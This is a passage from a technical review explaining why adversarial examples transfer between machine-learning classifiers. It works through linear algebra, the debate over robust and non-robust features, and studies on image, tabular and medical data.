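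But attacks don't always transfer better from a more robust surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attacks, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's rank and how well nine kinds of attack transferred from it. Picking the less fragile surrogate worked for every linear method on digits, but it may not work for networks that already have defences.

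When an attack alters a financial or medical record in a table, the record must still make sense. A salary, for example, cannot be negative. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks under such constraints on credit applications, web addresses and intensive-care records. The surrogates were large pretrained models that classify a new table from examples supplied with it. The attacks transferred to random forests and boosted decision trees, and to a lesser extent to deep networks. The study did not include a linear classifier.

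## Why do models agree on the same wrong class, and does this extend to neural networks?

If there are only two classes, two models that misclassify the same input must choose the same wrong class, but with more classes, a perturbation that fools both models can lead them to different wrong classes.

### Ranking the wrong classes

A perturbation r changes the score of class k by wₖ·r, where wₖ is the weight vector for that class. If r changed every score by the same amount, the predicted class would stay the same, so only the differences between weight vectors matter. If the correct class is y, r raises the score of another class k relative to the score of y by (wₖ − w_y)·r. The model makes an error when, for at least one class k, this increase is larger than the original gap between the scores of y and k.

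A perturbation can lower the correct class's score by the same amount in two models and still make them predict different wrong classes. Suppose both models give an image of a 4 a score of 6 for "4", 4 for "9" and 3 for "7", and the perturbation lowers the score for "4" by 2 in both. If it also raises the first model's score for "9" by 1, that model predicts 9. If it instead raises the second model's score for "7" by 2, that model predicts 7. The models agree on a wrong class only when that class has the highest score in both after the perturbation.

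The component that the models' weights share makes them likely to agree on the same wrong class. Suppose all the class weight vectors have the same squared length a, and any two of them have the same dot product c. An attacker who moves an input of class y towards class j adds a multiple of w_j − w_y to it. For each unit of this vector, the score of class j gains 2(a − c) on the score of class y, and the score of every other class gains a − c, so class j catches up twice as fast as the others.

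In a target trained on a separate sample, the private parts of the weights are nearly perpendicular to this step, so the shared parts largely determine which rival gains most. Low alignment should therefore reduce the number of errors more than it reduces agreement among them. The starting scores also matter, because a weak push changes the label only of inputs already near a boundary, and those usually go to whichever rival was closest.

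### Do networks resemble a linear classifier?

Goodfellow and colleagues extend their stability hypothesis to neural networks by proposing that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. If so, the networks would share that classifier's weaknesses, including its wrong answers. They argue that designers make networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. One example is the maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. When the researchers moved a digit along the sign of a maxout network's gradient, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes.

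"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the hypothesis by making adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network. The table shows how often each pair of models gave the same label.

| Models compared | All digits that fooled the maxout network | Digits that fooled both models compared |
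|---|---|---|
| Softmax and maxout | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF and maxout | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| RBF and softmax | – | 53.6% |

The first column depends on both how often the second model made an error and how often that error matched the maxout network's. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the linear softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network about 29%. The second column measures agreement only when the second model made an error, and the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's wrong class far more often than the RBF network did.

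Two models that guessed evenly among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but models choose some digits more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s. Two models with this distribution of answers would agree at least 21% of the time even if their answers were otherwise unrelated. Some digits also look alike, so if a perturbation makes a 4 look less like a 4, almost any reasonable classifier may answer 9.

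Such shared confusions could explain much of the RBF network's 54% agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues instead take its agreement with softmax as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because it has no control for confusions that any two digit classifiers would share. The 30-point gap between softmax and RBF is better evidence for the linear account than the 84.6% alone, although the two figures come from different sets of digits.

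The test also used only one dataset, MNIST, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis leaves some of the maxout network's mistakes unexplained.

*Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) measured agreement between networks on three other image collections with ten classes each, using only images that every model had classified correctly. Most of the adversarial images that fooled the target received the same wrong label from both networks. Across targets, the share of images with the same wrong label had a correlation above 0.99 with the share that fooled the target at all. Part of that correlation arises because the first group makes up most of the second.

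Even two networks with the same design and initial weights gave different wrong labels to about 20% of the images from a one-step targeted attack on one dataset. Larger perturbations produced more matching mistakes but did not reduce the share of different ones. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can add patterns typical of two classes, such as dog and frog, and that one network relies more on the dog patterns and the other on the frog patterns. In the linear case, this would mean that the two models rank the rival classes differently.

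### Choosing the wrong class in advance

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* compared untargeted and targeted transfer using five ImageNet networks and 100 images. Untargeted attacks computed from one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of images. In targeted attacks, the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class on only 0% to 4% of images.

The paper's targeted attacks used target classes unlike the true ones, so shared confusions could not help the attacker. Untargeted attacks accept any wrong class, and the paper found some agreement among the wrong labels that different networks gave. As a picture of an anemone fish moved along one network's gradient, the labels from three other, related networks all changed first to "orange". Farther from the original image, their labels differed. In a plane containing that gradient and a random direction,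 each of the five networks produced at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a simple gradient step could not reach most classes.

Attacking four networks together raised the success rate of targeted attacks on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. We would expect an improvement if models have shared and private parts, because averaging several models preserves the shared part and weakens the private ones. But these perturbations were also about a third larger, which may explain some of the improvement.

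The paper rejects alignment as an explanation for transfer between ImageNet networks because their gradients were almost perpendicular. However, the perturbations that transferred were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, while changes below 2 were enough to fool the surrogate. For linear models, a perturbation that much larger than necessary would transfer with a gradient cosine of only about 0.09, which is almost perpendicular. This calculation is rough because networks are not linear over such distances, but it means that nearly perpendicular gradients do not rule out a shared linear trend.

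### Attacks that transfer in only one direction

If neural networks closely resembled linear classifiers, attacks should transfer between the two in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested only transfer from networks to linear models. Charles and colleagues studied both directions and found a large difference between them.

Their proof concerns networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds up these outputs with non-negative weights and labels the input positive if the total exceeds a threshold. The inputs it labels negative then form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

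Let v be the direction from a negative training example to a positive one, both of which the network classifies correctly. Moving any input in the negative region far enough along v takes it out of the region. If the path stayed inside forever, the region, being convex, would also contain the parallel path from the negative example, but that path passes through the positive example, which is outside the region. So v, which works for every accurate linear classifier, is also an adversarial direction for every such network that classifies the training set correctly, at all inputs the network labels negative.

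The maximum-margin direction, which works for all accurate linear classifiers, can fail on a network. Suppose the negative example is at (0, 0) and the positive ones are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). A network can separate the classes by classifying a point as positive whenever its second coordinate is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Moving the negative example along (1, 0) doesn't change its second coordinate, so the network's output stays the same. Moving it 0.71 towards (1, 1) takes it to (0.5, 0.5), which is on both the maximum-margin classifier's boundary and the network's.

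In their MNIST experiment, attacks from neural networks worked on the 50 SVMs, but attacks computed from SVMs fooled 50 networks only slightly more often than random noise did. Attacks transferred well between networks trained on different subsets, so the networks shared weaknesses that the SVM attacks did not exploit. This is strong evidence against treating a network as a copy of a linear classifier. Charles and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries.

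However, a linear direction can fool networks. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* tested the class-mean shift of length 4 on networks that separate 3s from 7s. A fully connected network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 43%, close to the linear model's 39%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, fell from 99.9% to 76%. The shift is computed from averages over many images, so it contains almost none of the sampling error in an SVM's weights. SVM attacks may therefore be weak partly because of that error.

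Attacks from a linear surrogate have also transferred well outside image recognition. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on large language models that classify network traffic. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, attacks computed from logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.1% for attacks from boosted decision trees. The failure of SVM attacks on digit networks therefore does not generalize to all linear surrogates.

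One-way transfer also occurs between deep networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that attacks made with VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but attacks in the opposite direction did not. A difference between linear and nonlinear models therefore cannot be the only cause of such imbalances.

### How much two networks share

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures similarity in another way, by counting how many of the perpendicular directions that fool one network also fool a second. The share was about 56% (25 of 44) for the fully connected networks and 15% for the convolutional networks. The search for these directions assumes that the loss is roughly linear near each image, so its success supports the linear account. The low share for convolutional networks suggests that much of this local behaviour is specific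 to each network.

The same paper searched for adversarial perturbations only within the region around each image where the first network is exactly linear. It found one for 93% of images, but these perturbations transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary gradient step. The two networks may be more similar in the broad trend of their scores than in their exact linear functions near an image. But perturbations confined to a small region may also be shorter, which alone would reduce transfer.

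Networks can share adversarial inputs without having similar internal weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* considers two networks that compute the same function, where the second's internal representation is a rotated copy of the first's. Every attack on the input transfers perfectly because the outputs are always equal. An attack applied directly to the representation acts through the final-layer weight vector, which is w in the first network and its rotated copy Qw in the second. The attack's effect on the second network depends on the alignment between w and Qw, which is usually near zero for a random rotation.

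### Classifiers with hand-made features

Before deep learning, image classifiers often used features designed by people. One of these, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides an image into cells and counts the edges in each cell by their orientation. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether this coarse summary would filter out perturbations computed from a deep network, VGG-16. They changed each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 4/255.

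In one configuration, the accuracy of a linear SVM on HOG features fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. Across the classical models and HOG settings, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another deep network, by 14.4%. Hand-made features therefore gave no reliable protection, even though the attacker never used them.

The study attacked images that both the surrogate and the targets had been trained on, so it compares types of model, not models trained on separate data. Accuracy fell most in SVMs with a curved boundary. Even without an attack, such an SVM in the basic configuration classified 74% of its training images correctly but only 33% of held-out ones, so overfitting may have made it more fragile. The linear SVM scored almost the same on both sets, so the concern about overfitting hardly applies to it. The study also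 had no random-noise control and did not record which wrong classes the models gave.

A one-step gradient attack did more damage than a ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classical model and HOG setting, although the ten-step attack was stronger against VGG-16, the surrogate. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the longer attack overfits to the surrogate. They present this reversal as new for HOG classifiers, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already suggested that attacks may transfer less often when they fool the network they were made on more often.

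### Shared pretraining and shared training data

Modern networks often learn from two datasets, a large general one for pretraining and a smaller one for the final task. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the effects of the two in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors to label a face image as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as swapped or wholly synthetic faces, and the fifth contained all four, so the sets come from different distributions.

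The researchers used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attack methods, and a second attack that averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate of transferred attacks, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Averaged attack |
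|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing training data had little effect under AutoAttack but a large effect under the averaged attack, perhaps because averaging removes details that work only on one network and leaves patterns learned from the data. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also trained each detector only once, so the effect of random variation between training runs is unknown.

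Pretraining has a large effect, so two detectors with no final training data in common may still share some weaknesses because their pretraining data overlapped. Two linear classifiers trained from scratch on separate samples have no pretraining stage.

Average transfer was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the averaged attack. But the success rate rose to 64.5% with the most effective perturbation for each image, drawn only from surrogates with a different design and without the target's full training set. An attacker would need feedback from the target to find those perturbations, so 64.5% is an upper limit for that pool of surrogates.

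## Are the shared directions real features of the data?

Two models can share an adversarial direction because that direction carries information about the class, or because training led both models to the same mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the first explanation. They propose that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, even on new examples, but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so models trained on independent samples learn similar patterns. A perturbation that reverses a pattern for one model therefore reverses it for the others. People do not notice these patterns, so the altered image looks unchanged to them, and an explanation of the model that makes sense to them may leave the patterns out.

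### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For labels y of +1 and −1:

- a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it correlates with the label;
- it is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an adversary applies the worst allowed perturbation to every input;
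- it is useful but non-robust if the average is positive on ordinary inputs and negative under attack.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which perturbations the adversary may use.

Suppose an input has two independent components, as in the earlier example of a tilt not caused by overfitting. The first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the second has class means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. After scaling, their correlations with the label are 0.71 and 0.98. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers the first correlation to 0.64 and the second to −0.98. The second component is therefore a non-robust feature, even though it predicts the label better without the perturbation.

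### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made the network predict that class, and changed the label to match. A picture labeled "cat" might therefore still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

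If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and done badly on ordinary images. The table shows the new network's accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
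| Perturbed, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. Guessing would give 10%.

The lower figures, from the fixed targets, are the stronger evidence, because with random targets visible features can leak into the new labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but each perturbation then pushes the feature slightly towards the new label, which restores a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features. The classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test images right after training on the random-target images, but only 6.81%, which is worse than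 guessing, after training on the fixed-target images.

Leakage cannot help when the targets are fixed, because every visible feature predicts the wrong class. If every dog is labeled as the next class on the list, a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify ordinary dogs.

The two-component example shows how a model can succeed anyway. An attack of size 0.1 reverses the second component and hardly changes the first. Once the labels are reversed too, the first component predicts them backwards while the second still predicts them correctly. The best linear classifier has weights of 1 and 500 for the original data, and −1 and 500 for the relabelled data. When the classifier trained on relabelled data is given ordinary inputs, the second component adds an average of 25 to the score and the first subtracts 1, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.

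Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features to transfer. They trained networks of five designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that scored higher on ordinary images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. We would expect this if attacks transfer between models that learn the same fragile features. However, five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles the ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures.

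### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which the non-robust features are easy to find. The two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ, which is the class mean μ with its component along each principal direction divided by the variance in that direction, as in the two-component example.

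This classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations of the data, while the attacker's limit applies to Euclidean distance. A step of 0.1 uses the same amount of the attacker's limit in every direction, but it amounts to ten standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.01. Non-robust features occur in directions where the two measures of distance differ.

The paper proves three results about this model. In the first, the attacker pays a cost that rises with the size of the perturbation. For a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in all directions. A direction with variance s adds

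(Cs / (Cs − 1))² − 1

to the loss under attack, where C sets the cost and Cs is greater than 1. This term grows steeply as s falls towards 1/C, so the directions with the least variance account for most of the damage.

The second result concerns adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs. It leaves the learned class means unchanged but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

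where c is larger for a stronger adversary. In the two-component example, c = 0.01 turns variances of 1 and 0.0001 into 1.02 and 0.011, and weights of 1 and 500 into 0.98 and 4.5. The distance from an average input to the boundary rises from 0.05 to 0.26, but accuracy falls from almost 100% to 89%. As with a strong ridge penalty, accuracy falls because the weights that shrink most carried real signal. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a similar effect for a two-layer convolutional network on structured data: adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses that of non-robust ones.

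According to the third result, adversarial training can turn the weight vector towards the line between the class means. That line is the same for every model of the task, which may be one reason attacks transfer well between adversarially trained networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that a plain gradient attack transferred between such networks about as well as a leading attack designed for transfer. Models that have mostly stopped using non-robust features can therefore still share adversarial directions.

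### Two kinds of fragile feature in a linear classifier

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper. One of them, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the linear case. A linear feature has the form a·x / ‖a‖_Σ, where a is a list of weights and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. Its robust usefulness, meaning its average product with the label under the worst perturbation of size ε, is

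(correlation with the label) − ε × ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here ‖a‖_* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x. It equals the length of a under a Euclidean limit, or the sum of the absolute values of a's weights under a per-component limit.

For a single principal direction and a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, the ratio of norms is 1 divided by the standard deviation in that direction. Goh plotted the principal directions of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs and found that those containing fine detail were less useful and less robust. None was both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined directions in two ways to build features that were.

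One way to build a useful but non-robust feature is to add up many weak, fragile ones. Suppose 25 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label and a standard deviation of 0.1 before scaling. Their sum, with signs chosen to match the label, has a correlation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. The ratio of norms stays at 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 lowers the robust usefulness by 1, to −0.5. Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

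The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation with either the label or x₁. The feature x₁ + 50x₂ has a correlation of 0.80 with the label, and a perturbation of length 0.05 lowers its robust usefulness to −1.4. It therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its correlation with the label comes entirely from x₁, which is robust, and the x₂ term that makes it fragile is useless.

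This mixture is a problem for the definition because an overfitted classifier's weights also combine a shared part that carries signal with a private part that does not. If such mixtures count as non-robust features, we cannot tell from finding one whether a weakness comes from the data or from overfitting. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For a linear feature on digit images, we could construct such a non-robust feature by adding a huge weight to a pixel that is black in every image.

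In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that the definition allows these mixtures, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on x₁ + 50x₂ changes almost only x₂. After relabelling, x₁ would predict the wrong class and x₂ would predict the new label, so a model trained on the result would do badly on ordinary inputs. The networks in the experiment did much better than chance. The case for real fragile features therefore depends on the experiment. When the exchange appeared, there was still no definition that separated Goh's two kinds of feature.

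### Attacks that spare other models

Nakkiran also showed that an attacker can find adversarial examples without using shared features. The attack perturbs an image until one network assigns it a chosen wrong class while ten other networks still classify it correctly. All the networks had the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with perturbations of this kind. All figures are percentages.

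| Size limit and attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, ordinary | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Max norm, sparing other networks | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean, ordinary | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Euclidean, sparing other networks | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The attack works almost every time on its own target and almost never on another network. A new network trained on the attacked images learned nothing useful from the attack, and its accuracy was 2.5%. This is below chance because the network learned from the visible content of the images instead, and gave ordinary images the label of the next class 75.9% of the time.

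Even with the ordinary max-norm attack, the new network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). Engstrom and colleagues found the correct label more often in their own experiment, as did Nakkiran with the ordinary Euclidean attack (33.2% correct, 27.3% shifted). The attack used to make the training images therefore affects how strongly a network favors fragile features over visible ones.

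The same method works on linear classifiers. An attacker who knows several models can average their weight vectors to estimate the shared part, subtract that from the target's weights, and perturb inputs along the private part. A new model trained on such perturbations would learn only the private part, which carries no information about the class. In Nakkiran's networks, the private part came from different starting weights, but a ridge classifier has a single best solution for each training set, so two trained with the same penalty can differ only because their samples differ.

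Nakkiran's other example contains no real fragile pattern. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its classification of almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to classify nearly identical images differently, which made its output very sensitive to small changes.

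Engstrom and colleagues agree that such weaknesses exist and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. The original paper already cited *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), in which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that even in a simple model, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the algorithm. A classifier trained on too few examples can therefore be fragile.

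They also argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and real features, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. When they added Nakkiran's attack to their plot of the five network designs, the new point fell close to the existing trend. The attack's design supports this reading, since keeping the ten other networks correct removes whatever those networks respond to from the perturbation, and both the transfer and the predictive signal disappeared with it. The networks all had the same training images, so some of what they shared may have been quirks of that sample, but quirks would not have helped a new network classify test images.

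### How much of an ordinary attack uses shared features?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit each kind of weakness. For each network they attacked, they trained four siblings that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how much an adversarial perturbation changed the siblings' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. If the fraction is near zero, the perturbation has exploited something peculiar to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

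On CIFAR-10, the fraction was below 0.1 for 39.6% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, for 14.5% at 5/255, and for 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful perturbations but rare among the largest, which nearly always change something the siblings also respond to.

This method treats failure to transfer as a sign of a bug, so it cannot by itself show that transfer comes from real features. A separate test supports the distinction between bugs and features. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images. Of the ordinary adversarial images, 95% kept the attacker's chosen label, while 86% of those made with Nakkiran's attack returned to the correct label.

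They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes barely raise the loss, removes mostly bugs. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average per-pixel change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

### Why perturbations contain information about labels

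Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, collected the perturbations from many images and labelled each with the class of its image. They found that a linear classifier can often predict the class from the perturbation alone. This is obvious for a two-class linear model, because the perturbations for the two classes point in opposite directions.

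They prove the same for a two-layer network with random weights. The network's gradient at an input is a sum over the hidden units that the input activates, which is about half of them. Summing over all the units instead gives a vector that does not depend on the input. In a large network, the gradient at any input has a cosine of about 0.71 with this vector. A one-step attack moves along the gradient or against it depending on the label, so this vector separates the perturbations of the two classes. The proof also covers trained networks whose weights have stayed close to their starting values.

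In experiments on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier perfectly fitted the perturbations from a ResNet-18 trained in small steps, and it also worked on perturbations of test images. With larger training steps the fit was no longer perfect, but the perturbations were still easier to classify than the images themselves.

Linear separability is weak evidence that perturbations contain real features, because perturbations made against a network that has learned nothing are also linearly separable. The attacker uses the label to choose each perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. To learn whether that information has anything to do with the data, we have to train a model on perturbations and test it on ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

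Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why such a test can succeed. They study two-layer networks so wide that the weights hardly move during training. In the simplest version of their result, a perturbation of the input xₙ is parallel to

Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ,

apart from a small remainder. The sum runs over all the training examples, and Φ is a positive number that depends on how often random hidden units respond to both inputs. A single perturbation can therefore hold information about the whole training set. If Φ were constant, the sum would be proportional to the average of y·x, which is the weight vector of the classifier in the earlier Gaussian calculation.

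They then prove that a second network trained only on perturbations gives the same answer as the first on any input that is far enough from the boundaries of two functions that approximate the networks, provided both functions also give the same answer for that input. These conditions are easier to meet when inputs are high-dimensional. Their 2024 result holds for any data distribution, whereas an earlier theorem, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, required all the training examples to be perpendicular to one another.

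The theorem holds for any distribution, including one whose labels are random. It guarantees that the second network copies the first, so the second is accurate only if the first is. With linear classifiers, the copy can be exact. A perturbation towards the label t is a positive multiple of t·w, so multiplying each perturbation by its label and averaging recovers the direction of w, including its private part. That private part can be large even if the classifier is accurate. A new model's success therefore shows that the perturbations contain some real signal, but they may also contain a lot of noise.

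Engstrom and colleagues discuss the related objection that the relabelled images merely transmit the first network's weights. They grant that d + 1 points labelled by a linear model are enough to recover it, where d is the number of input components. But deep networks need far more points, and the experiment also worked when the new network had a different design, so the new network cannot have copied the weights. It can still copy the features that the first network used, and those features worked on ordinary test images.

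### Predictive features that fail elsewhere

Fragile features are real in the sense that they help classify new examples from the same distribution. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that they therefore cannot be mere overfitting. It suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

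Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a higher standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a real feature should help under several learning methods, including ones that use no labels. They built one set of images containing only non-robust features and another containing only robust ones, trained networks on each, and fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal representations. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on Tiny ImageNet as a fraction of the accuracy with natural images. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of one image alike, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise from images.

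| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

A feature can predict the label well and still be of little use for describing an image. In the two-component example, the fragile component is the better predictor but accounts for only about 0.1% of the total variance, so a method that learns without labels could easily ignore it. This is a reason to doubt Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

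In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The targets were random, so leakage from visible features may account for some of this accuracy.

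They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On unaltered tissue slides, the ordinary network was more accurate (88.55% against 76.08%). Blurring, noise, contrast changes and similar alterations reduced its accuracy to 24.89%, and the adversarially trained network's to 45.78%. The same reversal occurred in every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. Most networks trained only on relabelled images did little better than chance on the altered images, so the fragile features they had learned were predictive mainly under the original imaging conditions.

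## What does transfer reveal about the features that models share?

Two models can rely on the same predictive pattern in the data, robust or non-robust, and still represent it differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue that the way a network packs its features together can make it vulnerable, and that attacks transfer between networks that pack their features in similar ways. Their simplest networks are linear, so the algebra of weight vectors still applies.

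### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, h. According to a common hypothesis, a feature in this sense is a direction v in the space of such lists. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's output is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. With directions of length 1, reading feature j by taking the dot product with vⱼ gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

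The sum is called interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has at most m perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. Ordinary inputs contain few features at once, so interference stays small, but an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary data never do.

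Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task with K classes. The input x lists the evidence for each class as numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network's encoder Wₑ maps x to h = Wₑx, which has only m numbers. The network then gives class c the score w_c·h, where w_c is the class's read-out vector. Since both steps are linear, the network is a linear classifier in which class c has the weight vector Wₑᵀw_c. After training, the direction that Wₑ gives to a class's evidence nearly matches that class's read-out vector.

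Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each fit three classes into two dimensions. In both, classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (0.71, −0.71) in network B. Suppose an input has 0.6 units of evidence for class 2 and none for the others. An attacker then adds 0.5 units for class 3, which leaves class 2 as the right answer.

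| | Score, class 1 | Score, class 2 | Score, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, before | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Network A, after | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Network B, before | 0 | 0.60 | −0.42 |
| Network B, after | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Network B now classifies the input as class 1, even though the input contains no evidence for that class. In that network, evidence for class 3 also counts for class 1 and against class 2. Network A still classifies the input correctly.

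### The best attack and its invariance under rotation

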